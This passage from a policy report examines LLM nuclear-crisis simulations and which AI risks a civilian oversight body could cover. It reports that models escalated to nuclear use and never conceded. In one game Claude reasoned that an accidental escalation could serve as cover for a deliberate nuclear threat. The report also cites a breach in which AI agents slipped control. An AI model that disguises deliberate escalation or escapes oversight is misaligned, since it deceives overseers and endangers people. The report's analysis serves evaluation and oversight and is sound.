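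In each turn, both leaders assessed the crisis and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and, without seeing the other's choice, chose one of 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention.

At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76%. The table converts Payne's percentages for each model into counts. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself.

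| Model | Reached battlefield nuclear use | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Only Gemini chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it both times through a rule that simulated accidents. Under this rule, any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of escalating by one to three steps, and the rival saw the result but was not told it was unintended.

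*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Claude may simply have been luckier than GPT-5.2. This is a good objection, because an accident took GPT-5.2 from level 725 on Payne's scale to the maximum of 1,000, and one could also have taken Claude there from 850, where it often stopped.

The accident rule also produced a small version of the problem a government would face after a breach like the one at Hugging Face. In one game Claude reasoned that its rival could not know Claude's last escalation had been accidental, and that this might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. A side can therefore benefit from its own accidents, which gives its rival some reason to doubt an apology.

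No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was the most sensitive to deadlines. It reached battlefield nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline.

### What simulated leaders can show

Simulations like Payne's can reveal behaviour that an ordinary safety test would miss. GPT-5.2 would have looked cautious if tested only without deadlines. A standard for AI military advisers, whoever writes it, should therefore require tests that vary the time pressure as well as the scenario.

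The simulations cannot show how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons because of AI. Payne's rules favoured escalation, since the side that chose the more extreme action usually gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and a side with enough territory won the game. The simulated leaders also had no cabinet or voters to restrain them.

We can learn just as little about the real world from the number of accidents, because Payne set the odds. With a 10% chance of an accident per move, ten nuclear-level moves would have a 65% chance of producing at least one, so it is not surprising that 86% of the games had an accident.

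Payne calls the scenarios artificial and says that 21 games are too few to establish every finding with confidence. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes his work as more carefully qualified than most of the headlines about it.

A real command system would also use a model differently. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. An army would more plausibly have one summarise reports or draft options for an officer, so much would depend on whether the officer rejected bad advice. Neither experiment tested this, because neither included a human decision-maker. Rivera and colleagues warn that people may come to follow a model's advice with little thought.

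*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English. It also cites research showing that a model's expressed values vary with the language of the prompt and that safety training works unevenly across languages. Payne's results may therefore apply less to a Chinese command system than to an American one.

A civilian body could run such simulations on commercial models before armed forces bought them. But according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, researchers do not yet have a way to verify that a model will not escalate catastrophically. The body would also never test older classifiers that armies had built for themselves.

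### Fast escalation between automated forces

The systems of two armed forces could also react to each other faster than commanders could follow. For example, a ship's automatic defences might shoot down a drone, and the rest of the swarm might treat the shot as an attack and respond.

Stock markets offer a rough comparison. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and mostly recovered within about half an hour, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. The price of one important futures contract stopped falling after its exchange paused trading for five seconds. If the automated systems of two opposing navies reacted to each other in a similar way, there would be no equivalent of the exchange to pause both sides.

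There is little direct evidence for this danger. In some of Rivera and colleagues' simulations, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn, and they found no pattern that predicted these jumps. But their models played governments that acted once a day, whereas air defences act in seconds. A civilian mandate would not cover this danger, because the systems on both sides would belong to armed forces.

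### How far a civilian mandate reaches

| Path | Where it would probably start | Evidence so far | What a civilian mandate would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | Terrorists using public models, or secret state programmes | States have run such programmes without AI; little is public on military AI | Most of the danger from terrorists, none from state programmes |
| Large cyberattacks | Criminals, military cyber units or a developer's own tests | The Hugging Face breach, with limited damage | Commercial models and company tests, but not military versions |
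| Loss of control | Wherever developers train and test frontier models, which today is mostly in companies | The same breach, after which OpenAI regained control | Most of it, as long as companies do most of the training |
| AI in nuclear command | Armed forces of nuclear-armed states | Simulations without human decision-makers | Almost nothing beyond tests of commercial models |
| Fast escalation | Encounters between two armed forces | Simulations and comparisons with markets | Nothing |

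Excluding military AI would leave fast escalation entirely uncovered and nuclear command almost entirely uncovered. These gaps would weaken the body less than they might seem to, because both dangers depend mainly on how armed forces connect and use their systems. A body that specialised in training runs and model tests would not be well placed to judge that, even with a wider mandate.

Excluding military AI does more harm to oversight of the three paths that a civilian mandate partly covers, because the body would have the right expertise but could not enter military laboratories. How much it would miss depends on who has the most dangerous version of a model. At present that is probably a company, at least for loss of control.

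The public record of incidents also points towards companies rather than militaries, but it is biased. Hugging Face and OpenAI both published what had happened, whereas a defence ministry might classify an incident in which its agents broke out of a test. The absence of known military accidents is therefore weak evidence that there have been none.

The case for covering military cyberattacks and loss of control would be much stronger if an AI system were confirmed to have escaped from a defence laboratory, or if a military cyber unit were proven to have built agents much more capable than commercial ones. The case for covering pathogens would similarly be stronger if a defence laboratory had a biological model that outperformed anything companies had. If armed forces instead kept using commercial models with little modification, a civilian body's tests would remain a fair guide to the military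 versions.

The most useful evidence on nuclear command would come from experiments in which serving officers handled a simulated crisis with and without an AI adviser. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) evaluates the models themselves, in scenarios that include escalation and arms control. The simulation results would be much less worrying if officers usually rejected a model's aggressive advice. If they usually followed it, requiring a human to make the final decision would offer little protection.
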